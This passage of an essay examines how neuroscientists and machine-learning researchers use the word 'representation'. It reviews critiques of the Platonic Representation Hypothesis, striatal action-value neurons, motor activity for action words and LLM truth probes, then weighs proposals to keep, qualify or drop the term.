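where f(xᵢ) is the vector for item i, and the brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The table of all these similarities is the network's kernel. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each kernel and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three of the ten images closest to a picture of a lighthouse belong to captions that are also among the ten closest to its caption, that item scores 0.3. The alignment between the networks is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues calculated it for every pair of layers and kept the highest value.

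Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the networks shared 1.6 neighbours in ten on average, compared with about 0.1 in ten for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

A score above chance shows that both networks carry information about something that images and their captions have in common. It does not identify what that is. To get from there to reality, Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. Each kind of data records every event without loss, so that different events never look the same. Some networks learn by telling apart items that occur close together from items that do not. The best solution to that task makes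 the similarity of two items equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If two events each occur in 5% of moments and occur together in 1%, they coincide four times as often as chance would predict, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 2 bits. If pictures and words both recorded events losslessly, they would preserve these probabilities, and a network trained on either would end up with the same kernel.

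Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only under these assumptions. The assumptions can fail because a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". But even if they held, the shared kernel would reflect how often things occur together, which is information about the world in the thin sense.

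Huh and colleagues take the argument further, suggesting that if models are converging on an accurate model of reality, we might expect larger models to make fewer false statements. This conclusion needs a standard of correctness, because an accurate model is one that could have been inaccurate. A network trained on text that repeats a popular myth could capture the statistics of that text perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Huh and colleagues partly address this problem by adding that the training data would have to be a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements.

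Landau and Keren accept the engineering use of "representation" and a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on similar statistical structure, but they object to drawing conclusions about reality from alignment. Huh and colleagues link their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth. Landau and Keren reply that similar kernels cannot settle what any internal state is about, since this kind of evidence does not solve the disjunction problem. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the networks align but rejects the Platonic reading for a different reason. It argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

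Alignment scores can also rise with model size for purely statistical reasons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to counting neighbours, compares two whole kernels. If two networks produced only evenly spread random noise, their CKA score would be about d/(n + d), where n is the number of items and d is the length of each vector. With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which are less evenly spread, but larger models will still tend to look more aligned simply because their vectors are longer. They also have more layers, and the best match among more pairs of layers will be higher by chance.

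In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for both effects. They repeatedly shuffle which caption goes with which image, recalculate the score each time, and set the new zero at the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed. If that value is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.17. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

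Landau and Keren cite this result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. They seem to confuse that problem with chance agreement. Even a score of 1 after correcting for chance would not settle whether a state stands for dogs or for fluffy things. They also emphasise that many of the alignment effects disappeared, although the effect survived on the measure Huh and colleagues mainly relied on. Huh and colleagues had themselves reported that CKA showed only a very weak trend.

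A more damaging test of the original measure came from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). The original measure drew neighbours from only 1,024 items, so an image's ten nearest neighbours could be only loosely related to it. When the search covered 15 million items, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always include 1% of the items. The similarity between the two kinds of network therefore holds for broad categories but not for finer distinctions. In a separate test, longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

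Koepke and colleagues also report that later papers usually cite the hypothesis in its broad form, without mentioning the small sample or the one-to-one pairing of images and captions, and that some advocates of training on text alone have taken it as support for their approach. Huh and colleagues made the step to claims about reality explicit, called it a hypothesis and listed its limits, so the people who cited them bear much of the responsibility for the overstatement.

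### Do neurons represent the value of an action?

Many neuroscientists think that animals choose between actions by estimating how much reward each is likely to bring. In a standard model, the estimate Q for an action changes only after the animal tries it:

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α (R(t) − Q(t)),

where R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it did not, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.5, one reward raises it to 0.55. The larger the difference between the two estimates, the more often the model picks the better action.

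To look for these action values in the brain, researchers fit the model to an animal's choices, which gives estimates of both values for every trial. They then test whether a neuron's spike count is related to each estimate. They usually classify a neuron as an action-value neuron if its spike count is significantly related to exactly one estimate. Between 10% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, passed such tests, and the view that the striatum represents action values became widely accepted.

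In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the usual analysis to neurons that could not have been related to the action values. They randomly paired action values from simulated learning sessions with other neural activity. Slightly under 10% of the neurons should have passed by chance.

| Neurons | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
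| Simulated neurons that really track one action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing drifts at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with values from unrelated simulated sessions | 43% |

The errors come from slow drift, which Meshulam and colleagues also had to correct for in their mouse recordings. The test treats trials as independent, but firing rates and action values both change gradually over many trials. Adding trials does not help, and for randomly drifting neurons it makes the errors more frequent.

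Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, in which a neuron has to be more closely related to the action values from its own session than to those from other sessions. They applied it to recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, and about 2% would pass by chance. The stricter test also misses more true action-value neurons, detecting 29% of them in simulations, compared with 42% for the usual test.

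If a neuron's correlation with an action's value is accidental, the neuron carries no information about that value. The claims "the neuron correlates with the action's value" and "the neuron represents the action's value" are then both false, so the error doesn't come from the meaning of "represent".

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found another fault that does depend on what "represent" means. They simulated a learner that never estimates the value of any action. It only adjusts the probability of choosing one action over the other after each reward. When they simulated neurons whose firing followed that probability, the usual analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's value and falls with the other's, so the firing of these neurons should be related to both values. But spikes are noisy, and often only one of the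 relationships reached significance. The analysis then counted the undetected relationship as absent.

The classification is still correct in the thin sense, because a neuron that follows the probability of choosing an action carries information about the action's value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein consider the objection that the distinction is therefore uninteresting. They reply that reports of action-value representations are meant to support the idea that the brain explicitly computes action values and uses them to decide. A learner that never computes them could produce the same data. The charge of equivocation fits well here, since the evidence supports the thin claim but the field used it to support a theory of how animals choose.

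Later work has renewed support for the thin claim. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021), some of the researchers whose findings were in doubt reanalysed their recordings from eight regions of the rat brain. They argued that comparing sessions is too strict a test when every session has a similar pattern of rewards, because action values are then similar across sessions. They added tests that scramble a neuron's activity while preserving how slowly it changes. On those tests, every region except the outer part of the dorsal striatum had more action-value neurons than expected by chance. Several regions, including parts of the striatum, also passed the comparison of sessions.

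Depending on the region, between 77% and 100% of the action-value neurons were also related to the sum of the two action values or the difference between them. In their abstract, Shin and colleagues conclude that there are widespread "neural signals related to action value", which the data support. The title and discussion use "representation", and the paper opens with the view that these signals bias choices towards better options, but the reanalysis doesn't test whether they do.

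Even an experiment with an intervention may not test whether an animal uses a recorded signal. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in the midbrain of mice and recorded from more than 5,000 units in the striatum. Some of these units fired more or less depending on action values estimated from the mice's choices, and the paper concludes that the stimulation was sufficient to create "action value representations". The intervention shows what can produce the signal, but researchers would have to change the signal itself to learn whether the mice use it to choose.

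### Does the motor cortex represent the meaning of "kick"?

When people read "lick", "pick" or "kick", activity rises in parts of the motor and premotor cortex near those that control the tongue, fingers and feet. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller reported this in 2004, and it became central evidence for embodied theories of meaning, which hold that understanding a word partly consists of reactivating the brain systems for perception and action.

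Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis*, accept the observation but reject the conclusion, because the word's meaning might be worked out elsewhere and activity might then spread to the motor system through learned associations. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks they recognised it by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza also point to people with apraxia, who can no longer use familiar tools correctly after brain damage but in some cases can still name and recognise them. They propose that concepts are partly abstract, and that motor information enriches them when a person uses them.

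Decoding cannot show which of the two views is correct. On both, the motor cortex responds differently to "kick" and "pick", so a classifier could tell the words apart from the activity there. Both sides therefore accept that the motor cortex "represents action words" in the thin sense.

In *Conceptual representations in mind and brain*, Kiefer and Pulvermüller (2012) defend the embodied view with a broader range of evidence. They argue that concepts consist of features stored in the sensory and motor systems through which people acquired them. They note that some sensory and motor activity appears within about 200 milliseconds of a word, which seems early for something that happens only after the word is understood. They also cite interventions, including a 2005 study in which magnetic pulses over the arm area of the motor cortex sped up people's responses to arm words relative to leg words,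 and pulses over the leg area did the reverse.

The interventions are better evidence of use than the scans, but they are not decisive. The task was to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which people can do without thinking much about its meaning. Activity could also spread back from the motor cortex to wherever the meaning is stored and speed up the response. Early activity counts against the idea that people first understand the word and then imagine the action, but spreading activity can also be fast.

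Kiefer and Pulvermüller list the causal role of sensory and motor activity among the open questions, so they cannot have mistaken correlation for use. The disagreement over the embodied view is about how the brain works, and it would continue if both sides gave up the word "representation". The word is misleading in summaries, where "motor areas represent action concepts" sounds like a finding that has settled the disagreement in favour of the embodied view.

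### Does a truth probe find beliefs?

Probes for truth can lead to a larger overstatement than the other cases, because readers may conclude that a language model has beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their evidence was a classifier that could often predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Lying requires saying something one believes to be false, and a classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the model believes anything. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this kind of probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that did well on plain statements often failed on the same statements with a "not" added, which is hard to explain if they were detecting truth.

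Even a probe that handles negation could be tracking popularity instead of truth. Most true statements in a typical test set are widely accepted and appear often in print, so a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements will also separate popular from unpopular ones. To find out which the probe tracks, a researcher needs to test it on popular falsehoods and obscure truths.

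Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four requirements for a model's internal state to count as a representation of belief. The state should be accurate. It should be coherent, so that a model that treats a statement as very likely treats its negation as unlikely. It should be uniform, meaning that the same kind of state represents belief about geography, arithmetic and every other subject. And the model should use it when it produces its output.

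By these criteria, the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in Gemma does well on accuracy, and there is some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Testing coherence and uniformity would take other experiments. These criteria matter because a belief applies more generally than a single test can show. A person who believes that Paris is in France will use that fact when booking a train, answering a quiz or correcting a friend.

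Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reason about these steps more carefully than most. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and emerging from a process of selection. On probes, they write that if a classifier can tell from a system's activations almost every time whether a cat is present, the activations "likely represent the cat". Taken alone, that is an instance of the decoder's dictum, but in the next sentence they make the weaker claim that the activations at least carry mutual information with the presence of cats.

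They also recognise that a sufficiently powerful probe could itself learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from a stored list of moves. For evidence that Othello-GPT uses information about the board, they therefore turn to the experiments that edited its activations.

Even then, they do not conclude that language models have beliefs. They hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and that a model's output would have to be consistent enough that pursuing goals best explains it. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. So a truth probe shows only that a model carries information. Showing belief would also require evidence that the model uses that information and that it acts on what it takes to be true.

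### How common is the mistake?

The four cases show that the charge is sometimes right, but they are a poor guide to how often, because critics chose them for claims that were prominent and open to dispute. In three of them, at least some of the authors acknowledged the gap themselves. Huh and colleagues included a section on counterexamples and limitations, Kiefer and Pulvermüller listed the causal question as open, and Goldstein and Levinstein called their evidence on action inconclusive. A specialist who reads the methods section can also see what the researchers measured, whatever verb the title uses. The neutral ratings in Favela and Machery's survey suggest that many specialists may already read little into the word.

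This defence is weaker for readers who see only the abstract or researchers in another field. Koepke and colleagues found that later citations left out the original paper's hedges, even though the researchers citing it could presumably have read it in full.

Stricter wording would not have prevented every error, either. If everyone had written "correlates with", the drifting neurons would still have passed the test for action values, and longer vectors would still have inflated CKA scores. Such errors undermine even the claim that a state carries information, and researchers fix them with better baselines. Stricter wording would have helped most where the thin claim was true but researchers took it as evidence for a particular theory, as with neurons that follow the probability of a choice.

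Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein searched the literature and found 22 papers that directly related activity in the striatum to action values.

| What the papers reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Results that could equally reflect the probability of choosing an action | 11 |
| Signals for action values separately from other quantities, in designs where the values changed slowly | 6 |
| The value of whichever action the animal chose | 2 |
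| Changes in behaviour after stimulation of the striatum, interpreted in terms of action values | 2 |
| Signals for expected reward and choice, with no claim about action values | 1 |

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that none of the 22 papers they examined established that striatal neurons represent action values. The table of these papers overstates the number of errors, since at least one paper made no such claim. It is also weak evidence about the use of "represent" elsewhere, because Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein examined one hypothesis that they had reason to doubt.

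Counting such cases across a whole field would be much harder. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery call reviewing how even one discipline uses "representation" a "Herculean" task, which is partly why they ran a survey instead. Culcu's small review of machine learning papers did not check whether their evidence matched their conclusions. A useful count would record what each paper's experiment established, what the paper concluded, and what later papers cited it for. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that much of the overstatement may happen in those later citations.

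## Should the word be kept, qualified or dropped?

A different word might stop readers from drawing a thick conclusion when the evidence supports only a thin claim. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether that is reason enough to change how people write. Some think "representation" is useful even if no brain state literally has content. Others think some brain states do, and would reserve the word for those. A few would drop it.

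### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, who told Middlebrooks that neuroscientists have a purely informational or causal notion in mind, has a developed case for leaving the word alone. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan argues that no special relation connects a brain state to what it is about, and that the same state could have had a different content, or none. But she is a realist about vehicles, meaning that she takes the neural structures and the calculations they perform to be real. She calls content a "gloss", an informal description that researchers add because it suits their purposes. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this view as an alternative both to realism about representations and to fictionalism, which treats them as a useful fiction.

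One of Egan's examples is reaching for an object, which on one theory the motor system does by subtracting vectors. Suppose a hand is 10 cm to the right of the body's midline and 20 cm in front of it, and a cup is 40 cm to the right and 60 cm in front. Then

(40, 60) − (10, 20) = (30, 40),

so the hand has to move 30 cm right and 40 cm forward, or 50 cm in a straight line. A full theory would identify the neurons whose activity corresponds to each vector, the steps of the subtraction, and how the neurons carry them out. It would also include what Egan calls the ecological component, facts about the normal environment such as that certain neurons' activity varies reliably with where the cup is. Together these facts explain why the hand arrives at the cup, and a researcher can state all of them without using the word "represents".

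Researchers use the word anyway because they want to explain how a person succeeds in locating a cup and picking it up. Suppose a mirror makes the cup appear 20 cm too far to the left. The neurons perform their usual subtraction and the hand misses the cup. The mechanism is working normally, but if the researcher describes the activity as representing the cup's location, this attempt counts as a mistake and the ordinary ones as accurate. Egan told Middlebrooks that the science of digestion has no similar vocabulary because nobody expects the output of digestion to be rational given its input.

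On this view, the right gloss depends on what the researcher wants to explain. When a commenter asked how a theorist picks out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the state, Egan gave the example of a frog whose internal state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how catching prey helps it survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. The disjunction problem then needs no solution, because no further fact makes one of these descriptions right and the others wrong.

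Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that researchers can't find the vehicles without assigning content. An experimenter looks for a signal that correlates with something, such as a cue's onset, and provisionally takes the signal to represent it. Later results may lead the experimenter to revise both the choice of signal and the content assigned to it, for instance by shifting attention from the neurons' firing rate to their timing, or from single cells to populations. The brain contains very many candidate signals, and the assumed content helps to pick one out. Mace and Roskies therefore expect Egan's position to collapse into either realism about content or pragmatism about vehicles as well.

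In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the cue helps determine content but isn't itself the content. The correlation between the cue and the activity is part of the theory, but the interpretation isn't. A researcher might first suppose that certain cells in V1 represent edges, then find out exactly what those cells respond to and revise the description. The first guess helped to find the cells, but that doesn't make it part of the theory of what they do. This seems right, because the way someone discovers a thing rarely determines what it is.

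The more serious disagreement is about whether the mechanism alone provides the explanation. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) applies Egan's own criteria for explanatory relevance and argues that content meets them in some parts of cognitive neuroscience. Hutto and Myin argue from the opposite side, in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, that if talk of representation is only convenient labelling, there is much less reason to posit representations at all, and some cognition probably has no content.

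Egan's defence covers fewer papers than it seems to, because it treats talk of representation as a gloss on an account of a mechanism. A study that only decodes reward from a brain region gives no such account. Egan accepts that some neuroscientists misuse the word egregiously, and that philosophers wrongly cite neuroscience as having solved the problem of how brain states come to be about things. She also suggested to Middlebrooks that researchers use the vocabulary partly because they need to justify their work in grant proposals, though that isn't a good reason for the usage.

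### Using the world to model the brain

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers should study what the notion of representation allows scientists to do and stop trying to define it. He compares neuroscience with ecology, where a loss of trees can explain a change in fish populations even though biologists tend to agree that "fish" and "tree" have no good definitions.

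Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it works might treat some of its electrical states as 1s and others as 0s. They could then use the structure of logic as a hypothesis about the circuits, for example that one component outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. They describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion, and they debate how to model the part by debating what it represents.

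Richmond says that scientists use the environment to model the brain, whereas philosophers often say that the brain models the environment. Suppose a mouse leaves its nest, walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. The shortest way home is a straight line of 5 metres. If the mouse reliably takes the shortest route home from wherever it ends up, some process in its brain must turn states that correspond to the outward path into a state that corresponds to the way back. By thinking of certain neurons as representing distance and direction, a researcher can try out geometry as a model of how those neurons affect one another.

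He explains error in the same way. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. A researcher who wants to know how people recognise faces so well can label these cases misrepresentations and leave them out of the model, as mineralogists set aside "imperfect" crystals. But the errors may reveal something about the mechanism, in which case the researcher should model them. Neither choice requires deciding what the brain state was really about.

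Scientists do argue about what a region represents, though, as if there were a fact to find. Some think the fusiform face area represents faces, and others think it represents whatever a person has become expert at telling apart. Richmond replies that they are arguing about which tasks the area contributes to. Facts about faces are enough to model the area if its operations work only on faces, but researchers need a wider model if the same operations help to distinguish other things. He reads the debate over the motor cortex similarly. Some researchers model it as calculating with neurons tuned to features of the body and its surroundings, and others as a system that generates commands as its activity unfolds by its own dynamics. These are rival causal models, and experiments can support one over the other without a definition of representation.

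On his account, thinking of a region as representing reward is worthwhile only if the resulting causal model is accurate. This strict condition makes the word acceptable as part of a modelling strategy. But someone who reads "region X represents reward" in an abstract can't tell whether the researchers are proposing reward as a model or reporting that the model worked, and a decoding result is enough to justify only the proposal. In the striatum, for example, action values were a sensible model to try, but neurons that tracked the probability of a choice would have passed the same tests.

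### An unfinished science

In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity itself, arguing that nobody can yet remove it. Many philosophers excuse vague scientific terms because such terms help people with different methods work together. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think that may be true but is not enough, because it doesn't tell scientists when the benefits outweigh the harms.

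They hold that a scientific concept is partly defined by the knowledge it is supposed to help produce. "Neural representation" is supposed to help explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Scientists don't yet know whether the explanation will depend on single neurons, on networks or on how activity changes over time. Nor do they know which of the many features of the world that affect the brain will matter. Even the abilities they want to explain, such as working memory, are loosely defined. A precise definition would have to guess the answers and might, they argue, rule out good lines of research. They point to deep learning, whose success led many people to reconsider whether representations could be nothing like sentences or everyday thoughts.

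Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa compare "representation" to "homology", biologists' term for the correspondence between body parts such as a human arm and a bat's wing, which descend from the same limb in a common ancestor. Biologists have used the term productively without agreeing on a definition. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote the biologist Günter Wagner, who warned that defining such a concept too early "has the unfortunate effect of suggesting precision where there is none".

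They say scientists should not use the word solely for social or professional gain, or for purposes unrelated to explaining mental abilities. By this standard, its use in the grant applications that Egan mentions would be unacceptable if it served no other purpose there.

A reader of Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's essay asked how scientists will recognise success if they can't specify what they are looking for. The question seems answerable, because the essay specifies the goal, which is to explain abilities such as perception, and leaves open only the form the explanation will take. In the same way, doctors could tell that a treatment for scurvy worked long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

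A better objection is that the argument covers only one kind of ambiguity. It gives a good reason not to decide yet what all representations have in common. But a researcher who has only trained a decoder knows that the experiment included no intervention, and can write so even while neuroscience is immature.

### Reserving the word for the thick sense

Realists think content is a real feature of some brain states, and that scientists can find out which states have it. In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, which makes them as real as neurons. Richmond replies that such experiments establish only that the thing manipulated exists. Stubbing a toe on a tree is good evidence that the tree exists, but it doesn't show whether all trees share some defining property.

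Shea's theory explains why states with content should exist. Natural selection and learning favour whatever reliably produces a useful result, and one way to produce it reliably is to calculate with internal states that correspond to features of the problem. If the foraging mouse learned a separate route home from each of a hundred places, it would need a hundred habits, and none would get it home from anywhere else. If it kept track of how far east and how far north it had gone, those two quantities would be enough from any place. On this view, the correspondence between those states and the mouse's position explains why it gets home, regardless of scientists' interests.

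In her review of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Egan objected that his account relies on the theorist's interests without acknowledging it, and that it gives content no explanatory role. Patterns of firing cause the mouse's movements. Once a researcher has described these patterns, their correlation with distance and direction, and the history that preserved them, it is hard to see what content adds to the explanation.

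A realist can answer that content consists in those facts. It then explains nothing beyond them, but it can still explain, just as a gas's temperature can even though it consists in the motion of the gas's molecules. The complaint about interests is harder to dismiss. Someone has to decide which of the mouse's abilities to explain, and different choices may favour different contents. But once the choice is made, experiments can test whether the states correspond to distance and whether the mouse depends on that correspondence.

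Baker proposes that scientists use representational language only where evidence or shared assumptions support something thicker than a causal role, meaning that the state has a purpose and could be in error. If scientists neither think about nor care about content that could be mistaken, he would rather drop the word, because its connotations from art and politics would only distract.

His allowance for "shared assumptions" makes the standard easier to meet than it first sounds. Neuroscientists could still say that the retina represents light, because everyone agrees that eyes are for seeing, but they would need evidence to claim that a poorly understood region represents reward. The allowance could become a loophole, though. If everyone in a field already believes that the striatum represents action values, that is a shared assumption too.

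The usual objection to Baker's proposal is that scientists will ignore it. Favela and Machery doubt that reform can succeed, because philosophers have had little influence on the field and scientists show little interest in clarifying the concept. Machery told Middlebrooks that he used to favour such projects, but had looked for cases in which a reformed definition stuck and found few. Users either ignored the definition or soon changed it. Rosa Cao suggested temperature as a success, and Machery agreed, but added that it took hundreds of years. The scientists who worked with the concept also reformed it without philosophers telling them to.

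Machery gave some reason for optimism in the same conversation, which is in some tension with his claim about scientists' lack of interest. He said that every few weeks neuroscientists start another long argument on social media about what representations are, sometimes with two hundred people taking part. They evidently want clarity, although they have been having the same argument for some time.

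John Krakauer would set a stricter standard than Baker. He told Middlebrooks that neuroscientists should never use "representation" for informational content, and that a representation exists only at the moment of use. In his example, while he is sketching a map to a café, the half he hasn't drawn yet is a representation in his head. If someone distracts him, it becomes stored information again, which he could later turn back into a representation. Machery answered that a map of Paris buried in his garden is still a map of Paris. Cao pointed out that on this definition memories aren't representations unless someone is recalling them, which is odd because psychologists use the word mostly to talk about memory and thought. Krakauer's definition would prevent confusion with correlations, but few scientists are likely to accept it.

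### Dropping the word

In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), an early version of their survey paper, Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should either reform the concept of representation or stop using it. When they later summarised the published survey, they added a third option, an "epistemology of the imprecise", in which philosophers would try to understand why an unclear concept is so useful. The phrase comes from the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who studied the concept of the gene.

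Chemists successfully dropped the word "phlogiston", their name for a substance they thought burning released, when they replaced the theory behind it with a better one. Favela and Machery concede that neuroscientists would also need an alternative, one as widely accepted across neuroscience and psychology as representations are now. Favela has tried to provide one in his book *The Ecological Brain* (2024).

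In a later paper, *The Concept of Representation in the Brain Sciences*, Favela and Machery give more weight to tolerance. Middlebrooks summarised the paper as arguing that it may be fine for people to use the term in slightly different ways. Favela compared the word to "gene", whose looseness lets molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other where a strict definition might get in the way. Machery called the suggestion a gambit rather than a full answer, and thought historians and philosophers would have to investigate whether the imprecision helps. But Favela also told Middlebrooks that he still wanted to "get rid of this term altogether".

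The comparison with genes has a limit. Biologists with different notions of a gene may disagree about a gene's boundaries or whether a stretch of DNA counts as one, whereas readers with different notions of representation may disagree about whether the brain uses a signal at all. Cao thinks varied uses are fine as long as nobody switches between them and pretends to have an explanation. Krakauer replied that people plainly do switch, and that his own students had told him they were confused.

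Machery himself sees another drawback to tolerance. He thinks that even an empty use of the word steers researchers towards certain explanations of behaviour and away from others, such as the dynamical models of the motor cortex. Inman Harvey, who works on artificial intelligence, made a similar complaint in a comment on the summary of the survey. He believes that talk of representations has biased the design of neural networks towards pipelines in which information flows one way, and away from networks that feed activity back and run in real time. Neither of them measured this effect, which would be hard to distinguish from researchers choosing the favoured models because they work.

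The most radical argument for dropping the word came from the same reader who questioned the comparison with homology. The reader argued that however vaguely biologists define homology, they are still talking about biology, whereas content or meaning has no place in a description of physical causes. On this view, calling a firing pattern a representation is a category error, and more experiments can't fix it because no number of correlations will settle what a pattern is about. Neuroscientists already predict and explain everything they can with correlations and causes, so they would lose nothing by dropping talk of content.

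Egan also keeps content out of the theory itself, but she thinks the reader overlooks the theory's purpose, which is to help neuroscientists explain why people succeed and fail at things. Realists can answer more directly. When a cardiologist says that a valve is failing, the statement is about both physical causes and what the valve is supposed to do, and nobody considers it a category error. If brain states have functions in the same way, then calling one of them mistaken isn't a category error either. A critic who still objects has to explain what is wrong with theories that base content on function, which are meaningful but do have real difficulties.

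The claim that the vocabulary adds no predictive power also looks too strong. Nanda and colleagues read directions in Othello-GPT as "mine" and "yours", which let them use the rules of the game to predict the effects of their edits. Someone who refused to interpret the directions could record the effect of each edit, but would have no general way to predict the next one.

### A catalogue of senses

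If scientists cannot agree on one meaning, they could at least say which one they intend. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* proposes a catalogue for this purpose. Francis Fallon and Tomás Ryan led the group of sixteen scientists and philosophers behind it, which included Cao, Krakauer and Daniel Dennett, and they say they hold opposing views about the definition. The catalogue would cover uses ranging from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that works "offline", when the thing it models is absent.

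The group found all the alternatives problematic or controversial. Researchers could stay vague, which avoids interfering with anyone's work. They could adopt the minimal sense and say "represents" wherever neural data correlate with a task feature, but then it's unclear what the word adds to "correlates". The group's example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces the rhythm of walking and can do so without representing a leg anywhere, although some of its cells may correlate with a leg's position. Researchers could reserve the word for the maximal sense, a distinct neural state with flexible, abstract content that can become active without its original cause. Or they could eliminate it, as several writers have urged since at least 1990.

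A catalogue requires neither a theory of representation nor the assumption that representations exist. It would let scientists choose how specific a term to use, and the group hopes it would make people think before using the word at all. The essay argues for a catalogue but doesn't supply one. Pohl and colleagues come closer to doing so, because they define dimensions of representation, such as sensitivity and invariance, in ways that researchers can apply to data.

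Machery's doubts about reform apply here too, since the meanings of labels drift like those of any other words. But a catalogue is easier to adopt than a new definition. A biologist who dislikes someone else's concept of a species can still read a paper that names the concept it relies on. The harder problem is that a label such as "representation in the correlational sense" is as long as a plain statement of what the experiment found, and readers can understand the plain statement without a catalogue.

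### One sentence, four states of the evidence

In a hypothetical study, mice choose between two levers, and some choices earn water. The abstract includes the sentence "Region X represents reward." How to word that claim accurately depends on what the researchers did.

| State of the evidence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Decodable | From activity in region X, a linear decoder distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 90% accuracy (chance: 50%). |
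| Decodable, with confounds controlled | Activity in region X carried information about reward that licking, running and slow drift did not account for. |
| Used | Mice relied on region X's reward signal to choose: when we imposed its no-reward pattern after a reward, they switched levers as often as after a real failure. |
| Used, with errors explained | Region X represents reward: mice rely on its activity to choose, and when it falsely signals a reward, they repeat choices that earned nothing. |

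The defenders of the word would presumably accept it in different rows. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa could accept it in any of them, provided the study aims to explain how mice learn from reward. Egan and Richmond have the best case for using it from the third row on, where there is a mechanism to gloss or a causal model to test. Baker's standard requires the fourth row, and Favela would not use the word even there.

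Rewriting the sentence for a decoding result takes only a few extra words, since the researchers already have the number. But the new sentence is about a decoder and no longer suggests that they have learned something about how the mouse's brain works, so a reader who wants to know how animals learn from reward may well skip the paper. Losing such readers is fair if the suggestion was unfounded, but it gives researchers a strong reason to keep the shorter version, especially if competing laboratories do.

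Controlling for confounds reduces the amount of usable data. Suppose there are 1,000 trials, half of them rewarded, and the mice lick on 90% of rewarded trials and 10% of unrewarded ones. A decoder could then identify reward with 90% accuracy from a region that tracked only licking. To hold licking constant, researchers could compare rewarded and unrewarded trials separately among trials with licking and trials without it.

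| | Rewarded | Unrewarded | Trials left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse licked | 450 | 50 | 100 |
| Mouse did not lick | 50 | 450 | 100 |

Balancing leaves 200 of the 1,000 trials. With all the trials, an accuracy of about 53% would be convincingly above chance (two standard errors, if trials are independent), but with 200 the decoder has to reach about 57%, so a weak but real signal could go undetected. The rewritten sentence also names the confounds the researchers controlled for, so a critic can easily notice a missing one.

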